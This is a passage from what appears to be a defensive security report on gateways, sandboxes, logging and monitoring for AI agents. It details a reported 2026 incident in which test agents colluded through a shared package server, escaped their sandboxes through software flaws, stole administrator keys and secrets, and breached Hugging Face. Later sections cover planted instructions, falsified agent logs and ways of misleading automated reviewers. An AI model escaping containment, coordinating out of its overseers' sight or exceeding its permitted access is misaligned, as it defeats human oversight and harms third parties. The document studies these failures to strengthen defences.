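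Strict rules also block some legitimate work. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, aiAuthZ stopped seven calls that would have served the attacker. But it allowed payments only to known payees, so it also refused a legitimate first payment to a new one. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 100 to 80 percent. The attacks had already failed against both models without the gateway, so on this test it made the agents less useful without preventing any successful attacks.

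*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used third-party MCP gateways in their default settings. Four show the agent every tool at once, and the other three make it search for tools. With GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in tools or in the data they returned succeeded 47.2 percent of the time when the agent saw every tool and 30.9 percent when it had to search, while success on ordinary tasks was almost the same. Searching helps because the agent reads fewer poisoned descriptions, but it made no clear difference to attacks hidden in returned data. Each test was run only once, so small differences mean little, but the overall rates are a warning that sending every call through a gateway achieves little until someone writes rules that refuse harmful calls.

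For the other designs, the evidence comes mostly from the people who built them:

| Design | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | Prototype | The author's own tests |
| *Governed MCP* | Prototype | The author's own tests, on calls that the author labelled |
| OpenPort (Zhu and colleagues) | Specification with a reference program | The authors' own tests, which others can rerun |
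| Kubernetes design (Podala Narasimha) | Architecture with sample configurations | Four attacks worked through on paper, no measurements |
| AgentRunner (Pan and Hou) | In commercial use | The authors' own figures for 537 tasks |

### Is bypass "architecturally impossible"?

In Pan and Hou's AgentRunner, separate processes propose, review and carry out actions, and every action goes through a component called the ToolGateway. Pan and Hou make the boldest claim, that bypassing this gateway is "architecturally impossible", even with prompt injection. Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor offer a way to test that claim.

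The ToolGateway must always be invoked, and it would be if no other path led to the business systems. The paper specifies separate processes, but no network rule or credential broker to stop the proposing process from connecting directly to a database. It also reports no attempt to bypass the gateway. The platform's ordinary interface for human users relies on the same business services, so an agent that obtained someone's login might be able to act through it.

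Passing through the gateway also doesn't guarantee a review. A language model helps to decide how much review a task needs, and its first choice is wrong for about 3.4 percent of tasks. The system corrects some of these errors later, but Pan and Hou still report that high-risk operations ran without review at a rate of 0.5 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for a single agent with no such controls. This is a large improvement if the figures are right.

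The mechanism must also be tamper-proof. Trusted users can click once to release an operation that the reviewing process has blocked, and administrators can lower a task's level of review by hand. Their accounts therefore need the same protection as the rest of the mechanism. The stored record of each task also needs this protection, because AgentRunner uses it to restore pending approvals after a restart.

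The last condition is that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Pan and Hou give no size for the ToolGateway and leave formal verification to future work. Verification is harder because the tools accept descriptions in ordinary language as well as exact identifiers, so someone would have to establish how each tool interprets an ambiguous request.

The claim is therefore an aim, and the paper doesn't show that AgentRunner has met it. *Governed MCP* gave up a similar claim after a recount of the paths. Its gateway also has trouble with the third condition, because it runs inside an operating-system kernel of about 194,000 lines, similar in size to the supervisor that Anderson judged too large to verify. The gateway's most useful check is a language model, which nobody can verify line by line. Kodathala claims less and makes whoever installs the gateway responsible for closing other paths,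 which seems a more accurate way to describe any product of this kind.

### Calls that pass every check

The deletion tool has one purpose, so a gateway can check its inputs against a short list of rules. A shell runs any command it receives, so a model with permission to use it can do almost anything on that machine. *Governed MCP* blocked a command that would have overwritten a disk with zeros. But it allowed one that hid every file in a website's folder by renaming it, because each part of the command looked harmless.

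It is safer to limit what the shell can reach than to try to recognise every bad command. The Kubernetes design runs code that an agent has written in a disposable sandbox with no credentials and no outgoing network. A destructive command can then ruin only the sandbox. The drawback is that programming work often requires downloads, and each permitted download site is another exit to defend. (The next chapter covers the breach of one such component, the package server Artifactory.)

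A tool with a narrow purpose can still do harm through permitted inputs. Suppose an agent may email the company's accountant, and a planted instruction makes it paste the customer list into a message. The message would pass a permission check because the user is genuine and the rules allow both the tool and the recipient. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) identifies this as a limit of permissions for individual calls, which can't inspect inputs for sensitive content sent to an authorised destination. An attacker can also spread the harm over several calls, such as by having the agent read a private file in one and post its contents to a permitted site in another.

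Podala Narasimha proposes restricting which capabilities each agent can combine. Serious harm usually requires an agent to read untrusted text, have access to private data or powerful actions, and be able to send data out or change something. Removing any one of these greatly limits what a successful attack can do. In the Kubernetes design, one agent reads the logs but can't change anything or send data out. It passes a summary to a second agent, which plans actions and never reads the logs themselves.

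Suppose an attacker plants a line in a log that instructs any agent reading it to shut down the shop's checkout service to free capacity. The first agent can't act on it. If the instruction gets into the summary and the second agent follows it, the gateway blocks the request because its rules forbid reducing a service to zero copies. The attacker could instead try to make the summary attribute a fault to the wrong service. The second agent would then propose restarting a healthy service, which the rules permit with approval, and the engineer reviewing the proposal would have to notice that the diagnosis is wrong.

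## How does a chokepoint fail under attack?

An attacker who can't get around a chokepoint may be able to take it over and use whatever access it has. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's test agents did this to a server meant to let them install software without internet access. In March 2026, criminals planted malicious code in software updates for a popular AI gateway.

### A package server becomes a message board

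Programmers and coding agents build software from packages, ready-made components downloaded from public registries. OpenAI's research agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that confine a program. To supply packages without connecting the sandboxes to the internet, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches packages from the registries, stores them and hands them out. In the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, access to this copy was the only network access OpenAI allowed (OpenAI, 2026).

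The technical report that OpenAI published in August traces the trouble to tasks that agents couldn't complete as intended. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get to the internet through the Artifactory server, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking others to upload a file it was missing. Agents in other sandboxes found these notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which let them leave and read notes.

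On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board, along with some forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or its significance.

### The warnings

ExploitGym is a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. On 26 June, agents working on it started from the shared credential and used another unknown flaw to get administrator rights on Artifactory. They created accounts for themselves and later ran their own commands on the server.

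On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for services that accept connections. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The agents overloaded Artifactory, and it went down late on 4 July. The next day, staff found the unauthorised accounts and took the server offline. By 6 July, OpenAI had brought a rebuilt server online, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the vulnerable functions. It reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

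Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server came online, an attempt succeeded through a different flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes that fast repair is now the most important part of security. It claims that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't identify that event. If JFrog meant the compromise that staff found on 5 July, the patches didn't keep the agents in. If it meant a later event, the repair may have come after the break-in at Hugging Face. In either case, a patch fixes only a flaw that someone has already found.

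### From the server to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents also started a new message board on the rebuilt server, this time writing messages as folder names. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

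On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

Several agents inferred that Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, including 14 in one public dataset, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its live service, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was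 five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmarks.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the averages allow for the partial first and last days.

| Day | Main activity | Actions | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
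| 9 July | Escape, setting up remote control | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | Reconnaissance | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | Spread through the clusters | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | Internal network and source code | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July | Copying data out, clean-up | 1,130 | 1.3 |

These rates are low for software. OpenPort's reference limit of 240 requests a minute is about 45 times the agents' average on the busiest day. A general rate limit probably wouldn't have stopped this attack, although the agents may have worked in bursts and Hugging Face may not have recovered every action.

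Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI detected the trouble on its side on 19 July, when an alert about unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts led staff to ExploitGym. On 20 July they connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in and began the containment described in a later chapter.

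### Three kinds of weakness

| Weakness | Effect in the incident | OpenAI's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | Agents gained functions and rights that OpenAI hadn't given them | Automated searches for flaws, using its own models |
| A credential shared by many workloads | Agents in separate sandboxes could leave notes for each other | Removed it from new workloads in early July |
| Indirect network paths | Sandboxes had no internet access, but a server they could reach did | Bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through other services, except a cached one for specific work |

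In July, the agents made Artifactory, the chokepoint, open connections for them, so their traffic still passed through it. In this evaluation, the server therefore met Anderson's condition that the mechanism always be invoked, but it wasn't tamper-proof. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) generalizes this into the rule that a workload that can take over a permitted destination can reach whatever that destination can reach. An operator who audits a list of permitted destinations should therefore check what each one can connect to.

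### What carries over to customer services

This happened in an internal test environment, where OpenAI had left out several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models ran without classifiers to block dangerous cyber activity, and without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky tool calls that OpenAI uses in its products. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a version with safeguards, also took part. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

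The tasks also encouraged agents to look for other ways to succeed. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI later tested what its production safeguards would have changed. In preliminary experiments with the software and instructions of Codex, its coding product, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1 percent of the earlier level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on an attack it already knew about. Even with a hundredfold reduction in the rate, a service that runs hundreds of times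 as many agents could still have as many compromises.

GitLab points out that build systems, hosted sandboxes and tool servers often run code behind a list of permitted services similar to the one used for OpenAI's agents. A customer's coding agent that can reach only a package server is in much the same position as those agents, and an attacker may be able to steer it with a planted instruction. Attackers can also choose a model that has no safeguards. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it couldn't tell whether the model that attacked it was a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one.

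The incident is weak evidence against chokepoints on the path to the model. Artifactory controlled what the agents could reach but not their inference, so a stop at the inference engines should have worked on 27 June if someone had ordered it.

### Why the only exit attracts every attempt

When agents have only one way out, they direct all their attempts at it, and they can share whatever they find. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw that lets it out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

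$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

Of the 1,200 agents, only 1.2 escape on average if they can't communicate, but all of them can escape if the first to succeed posts its method on a message board.

An attack can also use an enormous amount of computation. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours, which would occupy all 3,200 GPUs of the invented provider in the earlier chapters for 39 days. GitLab, writing before OpenAI's technical report, dated the escape to the first hour of the test. That fits the July evaluation, but agents had been probing Artifactory since at least 8 May, and some of the July agents came from a model that had trained while the first message board was available.

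Hugging Face concluded that agents let an attacker try many more paths and replace failed attempts much faster. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, goes further and argues that the best models without guardrails will find an exploit if one exists. One incident can't establish that, but it is a sensible assumption when designing a system's only exit.

A single exit also helps the defender, because it is easier to watch. Build systems normally send a package server short requests for small downloads, and nearly all succeed, so an attack should stand out. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance described the environment as "a sandbox with a hole" and said it seemed to have been unmonitored. OpenAI's technical report shows that the monitoring did work on 27 June. Staff identified the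 message board but let the run continue.

### What the chokepoint holds

A gateway needs credentials to do its job, and many systems trust it. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials, which let them make new administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found this key material in a part of the server that anyone could read, and became administrators again.

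They then went further into OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 secrets from its secrets store, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. This activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows how one breach can threaten both the barrier and the monitoring, and a credential broker carries the same risk.

A chokepoint also connects everyone who uses it. Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was an ordinary failure of isolation, because OpenAI separated the agents but gave them all access to one component with a network connection. He is right about the layout, although an ordinary intruder would rarely have 1,200 helpers. A provider could reduce the risk by giving each evaluation its own temporary copy of the package server. All the copies would apply the same rules,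 but agents in different evaluations couldn't leave each other messages.

Artifactory is complex software that stores packages in many formats, manages accounts and credentials, and accepts plug-ins, whereas an agent that needs a package only has to download a file. According to Willison, the notes for one repaired version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff, but that isn't the number used in the attack. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, in late July, neither company had said which of the published flaws, if any, the agents had exploited. JFrog's security advisories also list a critical flaw that might give an attacker administrator access in the 7.161 series, which carried the July repairs.

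### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of language models, according to a security alert from NHS Digital. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, lists the affected versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

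The malicious code stole cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, and Kubernetes secrets, according to Trend Micro. It also had a bug that made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed. The bug exposed the attack when it crashed the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch.

Integrity360 says the problem was discovered at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. The attackers then used bots to flood the public discussion of it, and closed the discussion with accounts stolen from LiteLLM's maintainers. PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, so the malicious versions were available for just under three hours. Without the bug, they might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

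The attack was part of a wider campaign. Datadog Security Labs found that the attackers had already compromised several developer tools from the security company Checkmarx. A vulnerability scanner often has access to source code and credentials, so it is an attractive target for the same reasons as a gateway.

A gateway's rules can't stop this kind of attack, because the attackers replaced the code that checks the traffic. A company could have avoided both versions by waiting a day before installing updates. But waiting also leaves known flaws open for that day, and JFrog argues for fixing them fast. It seems best to hold back routine updates but install urgent security fixes quickly, once someone has checked where they came from. Allowing the gateway to open outbound connections only to the model providers would also help, because malicious code inside it would have fewer places to send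 stolen keys.

### Several layers or one small point

OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It now aims to protect each security objective with several independent controls that prevent, detect and limit attacks. High-risk code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network restrictions on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce these restrictions, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own boundaries.

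Independence matters more than the number of layers. Suppose two layers each fail 1 percent of the time for reasons of their own, with probability $p$, and a shared cause such as a stolen administrator key defeats both with probability $c$. The chance that both fail is

$$P = c + (1-c)p^2$$

With no shared cause, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01 percent. If the chance $c$ of a shared cause that defeats both is 0.1 percent, the total rises to about 0.11 percent, eleven times as high. Strengthening either layer would then achieve little until someone removed the shared cause.

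OpenAI argues that agents would have to defeat all the independent controls simultaneously. The events of 9 July suggest that they can also do it in sequence, because the agent first took over the virtual machine, then ran into the network controls, and then used Artifactory to get out. Layers still help in that case, since each one takes time to defeat and may set off an alarm. But the benefit depends on someone acting on the alarm. (OpenAI has since given its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity, a rule that the next chapter examines.)

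The case for a single small chokepoint goes back to Anderson, who wanted a mechanism that people could analyse and test completely. Every extra layer adds software with its own flaws, credentials and administrators. A download-only server with no user accounts, no plug-ins and no storage that agents could write to would have given them far less to exploit. The agents couldn't have posted notes in files or folder names, and there would have been no administrator account to steal.

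The Japanese version of GitLab's article *サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる* advises operators to block functions that build systems never use, such as those for administration and renewing credentials. It also advises them to let the server connect only to the registries it serves, and to set alerts for unusual patterns, such as repeated requests for packages that don't exist.

Verification can show that a server follows its specification, but the specification may permit something harmful. A download-only server would have correctly delivered the malicious LiteLLM packages to anyone who asked for them during those three hours. An agent could also send information out by hiding it in the names of the packages it requests. The proof applies only to the verified version of the server, and OpenAI warns that gaps often appear through a series of seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

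Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) think that tests of models with the strongest cyber abilities may need a completely isolated environment with no exit. Staff could copy the necessary packages into it beforehand. This is practical for an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, but not for a service for customers, which has to exchange data with the outside world.

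For services that need an exit, a small server inside several independent layers is safer than either approach alone. A small server gives agents less to attack, and the layers limit the damage if agents find a flaw in it. To be independent, the layers need different software, separate credentials and separate administrators. An operator can test this by assuming that an attacker controls one layer and listing every secret the attacker could then read. At OpenAI on 19 July, that list would have included credentials for the monitoring tool.

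## What can be logged and reviewed at a chokepoint, and how fast?

A chokepoint can record every request that passes through it, and software can check each one before it takes effect, but people have time to review only a small fraction. A review can prevent an action only if it finishes before the action does.

### Recording, checking and holding

Suppose an agent tries to email a customer list to an outside address. If the gateway only records the email, an auditor may find it weeks later and can at best prevent the next one. If software checks the email first, the gateway can refuse to send it. If the gateway holds the email for a person to review, that person can phone a colleague and ask whether the recipient is genuine.

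| Practice | Delay to the action | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Recording for later audit | Almost none | Repeats, and later steps if someone reads the log in time |
| Automated check before release | Usually milliseconds to seconds | Any action that the check recognises as harmful |
| Holding for a person | Minutes to hours | Harm that takes judgement or outside knowledge to recognise |

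Some automated checks don't delay the agent's actions. OpenAI's developer guide describes a check that blocks the agent until it finishes and a faster one that runs in parallel with the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents after the fact. The service can block the rest of a conversation, but this doesn't undo any action completed before the service flagged it.

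Whether the service can stop an agent also depends on how the customer connects. It can automatically stop conversations on OpenAI's Responses interface if the requests preserve their context in certain ways. Without that context, it can only send an alert. It doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks do.

### A log that shows tampering

A log is poor evidence if someone can change it unnoticed. In a tamper-evident log, each entry therefore contains a hash of the one before. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the hash of that entry is

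$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide the change, they have to recompute every hash from entry 500 to the end.

A computer can do that in an instant, so the chain needs further protection. One method is to include a secret key in the calculation, so that nobody without the key can produce a valid hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a log of this kind by changing, deleting, reordering and forging entries. The verification program detected all 500 attempts, as expected from the mathematics. The trials didn't include removing the newest entries, which leaves a shorter chain with no broken links.

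Another method is to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. An operator that does this every hour can secretly rewrite or cut off only the entries made since the last handover. Kodathala, whose tool gateway keeps a chained log, says that only such an outside copy can expose a privileged user who rewrites the entire database. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log kept within the operator's systems still requires trusting the operator.

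### What the log leaves out

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since they were added, but not that the entries were true or that every action was logged. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical and both pass verification, so nobody can tell from the log alone which history took place.

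Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed the same thing by experiment. They had the software that runs an agent falsify its own chained record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed verification every time. In a separate test, panels of three people read records carefully but noticed only 37 percent of the altered ones, and they wrongly suspected 10 percent of the genuine ones.

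A second log, kept outside the agent's software, worked far better. Dai and colleagues compared the two logs and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, had saved records missing tool calls that nobody had deliberately removed in 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent rejects some of the model's replies and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

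A gateway is a good place for the second log because the agent doesn't control it. In an invented case from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent's signed log lists three such emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. To show which of these happened, the gateway would also have to record which program sent each email.

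Proving the firm's claim that every email was approved requires a record of every email, though a single unapproved one would disprove it. The gateway's log isn't enough by itself because it omits any email that bypassed the gateway. Evidence that none did must come from other sources, such as the network rules and credentials that force traffic through the gateway, or records kept by the systems the agent acts on.

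OpenAI estimates that its monitoring does not cover less than 0.1 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents, mainly in custom or local set-ups, according to IT Brief UK. That could still leave up to 1,000 actions in every million unmonitored, and custom set-ups may also lack other standard controls.

An entry also needs enough detail. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agents requires seven fields in each audit entry, including the action but not its inputs, such as an email's recipient. Approvals are also hard to interpret, because an entry can show that someone clicked "approve" but not what they understood.

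Logged details can also be hard to find. When Anthropic's safety checks blocked a request to Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

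### How long the records last

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider analyses prompts and replies and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. Checks before release still work, but auditors have no text to examine later. OpenAI's monitoring service may also send these customers an alert without a reason, so they have to work out what happened from their own records.

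Anthropic restricted these contracts in 2026. Since 9 June, it has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It then deletes this data automatically unless the data is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic says review of the retained data is automated by default.

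Keeping records for only 30 days can be too short. The earliest file that OpenAI has traced to its agents on the Artifactory server dates from 20 April 2026, 90 days before staff detected the trouble on 19 July. OpenAI had records going back that far, but with a 30-day limit it would have lost all those from before 19 June, including records of the first message board and the agents' first access to the internet through the server.

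Deleting text from a log doesn't have to break its hash chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the contents of each entry, and an administrator can erase the contents but leave the entry in place, so the chain still verifies.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, announced a compromise in which the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. The company planned to introduce this in stages from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so the 30-day rule had a large exception within three months.

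Help Net Security reports that under the new arrangement, alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This protects confidential data, but the customer has to provide the reviewers, and the alerts would do little good if the people receiving them were the ones misusing the model.

### A million actions a day

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An automated checker catches 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

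$$10 \times 0.95 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 9.5 + 1{,}000 \approx 1{,}010 \text{ alerts}$$

Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are real, even though the checker judges 99.9 percent of all actions correctly. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false alerts than real ones. Reviewing the alerts at two minutes each takes about 34 hours of human time a day.

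An alert arrives every 86 seconds on average. Reviewing them all takes about 34 hours of work a day, but staffing takes more because someone has to be available when an alert arrives. A single reviewer working without a break could clear 720 alerts a day, and the backlog would grow by 290 a day. Two reviewers on duty around the clock could keep up. If alerts arrive at random, they would clear the average alert about four minutes after it arrives. Keeping two reviewers on duty takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs.

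A second checker that examines the alerts would help. In the last row of the table, it catches 95 percent of the real alerts and clears 99 percent of the false ones.

| Checker | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Review time a day | Harmful actions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,010 | 0.9% | 34 hours | 0.5 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,010 | 1.0% | 34 hours | 0.1 |
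| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 110 | 8.7% | 3.7 hours | 0.5 |
| Original checker, then a second one | 19 | 47% | 38 minutes | 1.0 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold cuts the reviewers' workload almost tenfold, while catching more of the harmful actions barely changes it. The second checker saves the most time, but it doubles the number of harmful actions missed. The calculation also assumes that the two checkers' mistakes are independent, but two similar models would probably misjudge many of the same cases.

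These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. With the original checker, a reviewer who approved every alert without reading it would be right 99 percent of the time, and reviewers must be tempted to do this after a few hundred false alarms.

### Classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures for classifiers, the programs that sort text into harmless and suspect. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported in January 2026 that the new version refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and would add about 1 percent to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The previous version added 23.7 percent and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

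Most of the saving in compute comes from checking exchanges in two stages. A simple probe reads numbers that the model already computes while it writes, so it can screen every exchange with little extra compute. It flags about 5.5 percent of them, according to a United Nations University summary. A classifier that uses more compute then reads both sides of the flagged exchanges, and the system combines its score with the probe's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the whole system uses one-fortieth of the compute of its baseline, a single classifier that reads both sides of every exchange.

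Of a million harmless exchanges, about 55,000 would get the closer check and 500 would end in a refusal. But the probe has to run where the model runs, so a company that reaches the model through its own gateway can't add a probe at the gateway.

The evidence on catching attacks is less complete. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious weakness and no "universal jailbreak", a method that works on many different harmful questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't show what share of harmful requests the system catches in live traffic. To measure that, Anthropic would need to know how many the system missed.

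Anthropic's newer models have broader checks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 and also review the files, search results and other material the model reads. Anthropic claimed at the June launch that the classifiers would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent, because a session can contain many requests and some of the triggers are correct.

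On its help page, Anthropic calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and acknowledges false positives, but gives no rate. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers against new threats.

These blocks don't need a human reviewer. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request normally goes to a less capable model, while customers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. False alarms inconvenience users but don't add to reviewers' work, so the check can handle more requests than any team could review.

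### A reviewer for risky tool calls

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox and must ask permission to act outside it. In one mode, a separate AI agent answers these requests, taking into account what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effect (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

In an illustration of the reviewer's use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stay in the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer examines the other 720, approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

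People would get three interruptions instead of 720. At the same ratio, a million actions would otherwise require 72,000 human approvals, which would take 200 hours even at ten seconds each. According to the paper, users facing so many requests approved commands they didn't understand or switched the restrictions off. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might do.

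The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. Its results on harmful actions come from tests that OpenAI designed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent goes too far, for example by weakening security or making an irreversible change | Denied 90.3% of cases |
| Planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data | Denied 99.3% of cases |
| Harmful sequences of actions from a hard monitoring benchmark | Denied at least one action in 96.1% |

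These cases are partly invented because real harmful actions were too rare in OpenAI's traffic to measure. Trębacz and colleagues say the system does not guarantee security, since testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, and could also act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not see it.

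### Thirty minutes to decide

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI set time limits for responding to its monitors, which read agents' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

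The rule makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. This default is easier to justify for a training run or a test than for a service that customers rely on.

Even if staff meet both targets, an hour can pass before they pause the activity. At the pace of the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 320 recorded actions in that time. That limit is also hard to keep. In September 2026, after OpenAI had published the rule, staff took two and a half hours to end a training run that triggered an alert.

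The rule can work only if serious alerts are rare. If each of the 1,010 daily alerts in the worked example took 30 minutes to review, reviewers would need 505 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A provider therefore has to page staff only for the worst cases, and risks giving a real attack too low a priority.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the early activity in July and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company ran this test itself, on an attack whose course it already knew. It doesn't say how many false alarms the same settings would have produced over those weeks, so the claim isn't enough to judge the monitor's overall accuracy.

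Outsiders can't easily check the claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give two members of Congress the logs of the July incident. And a page isn't a stop, as the alerts of June and July showed. (The next chapter covers OpenAI's plans for automated shutdown.)

### What one point can't see

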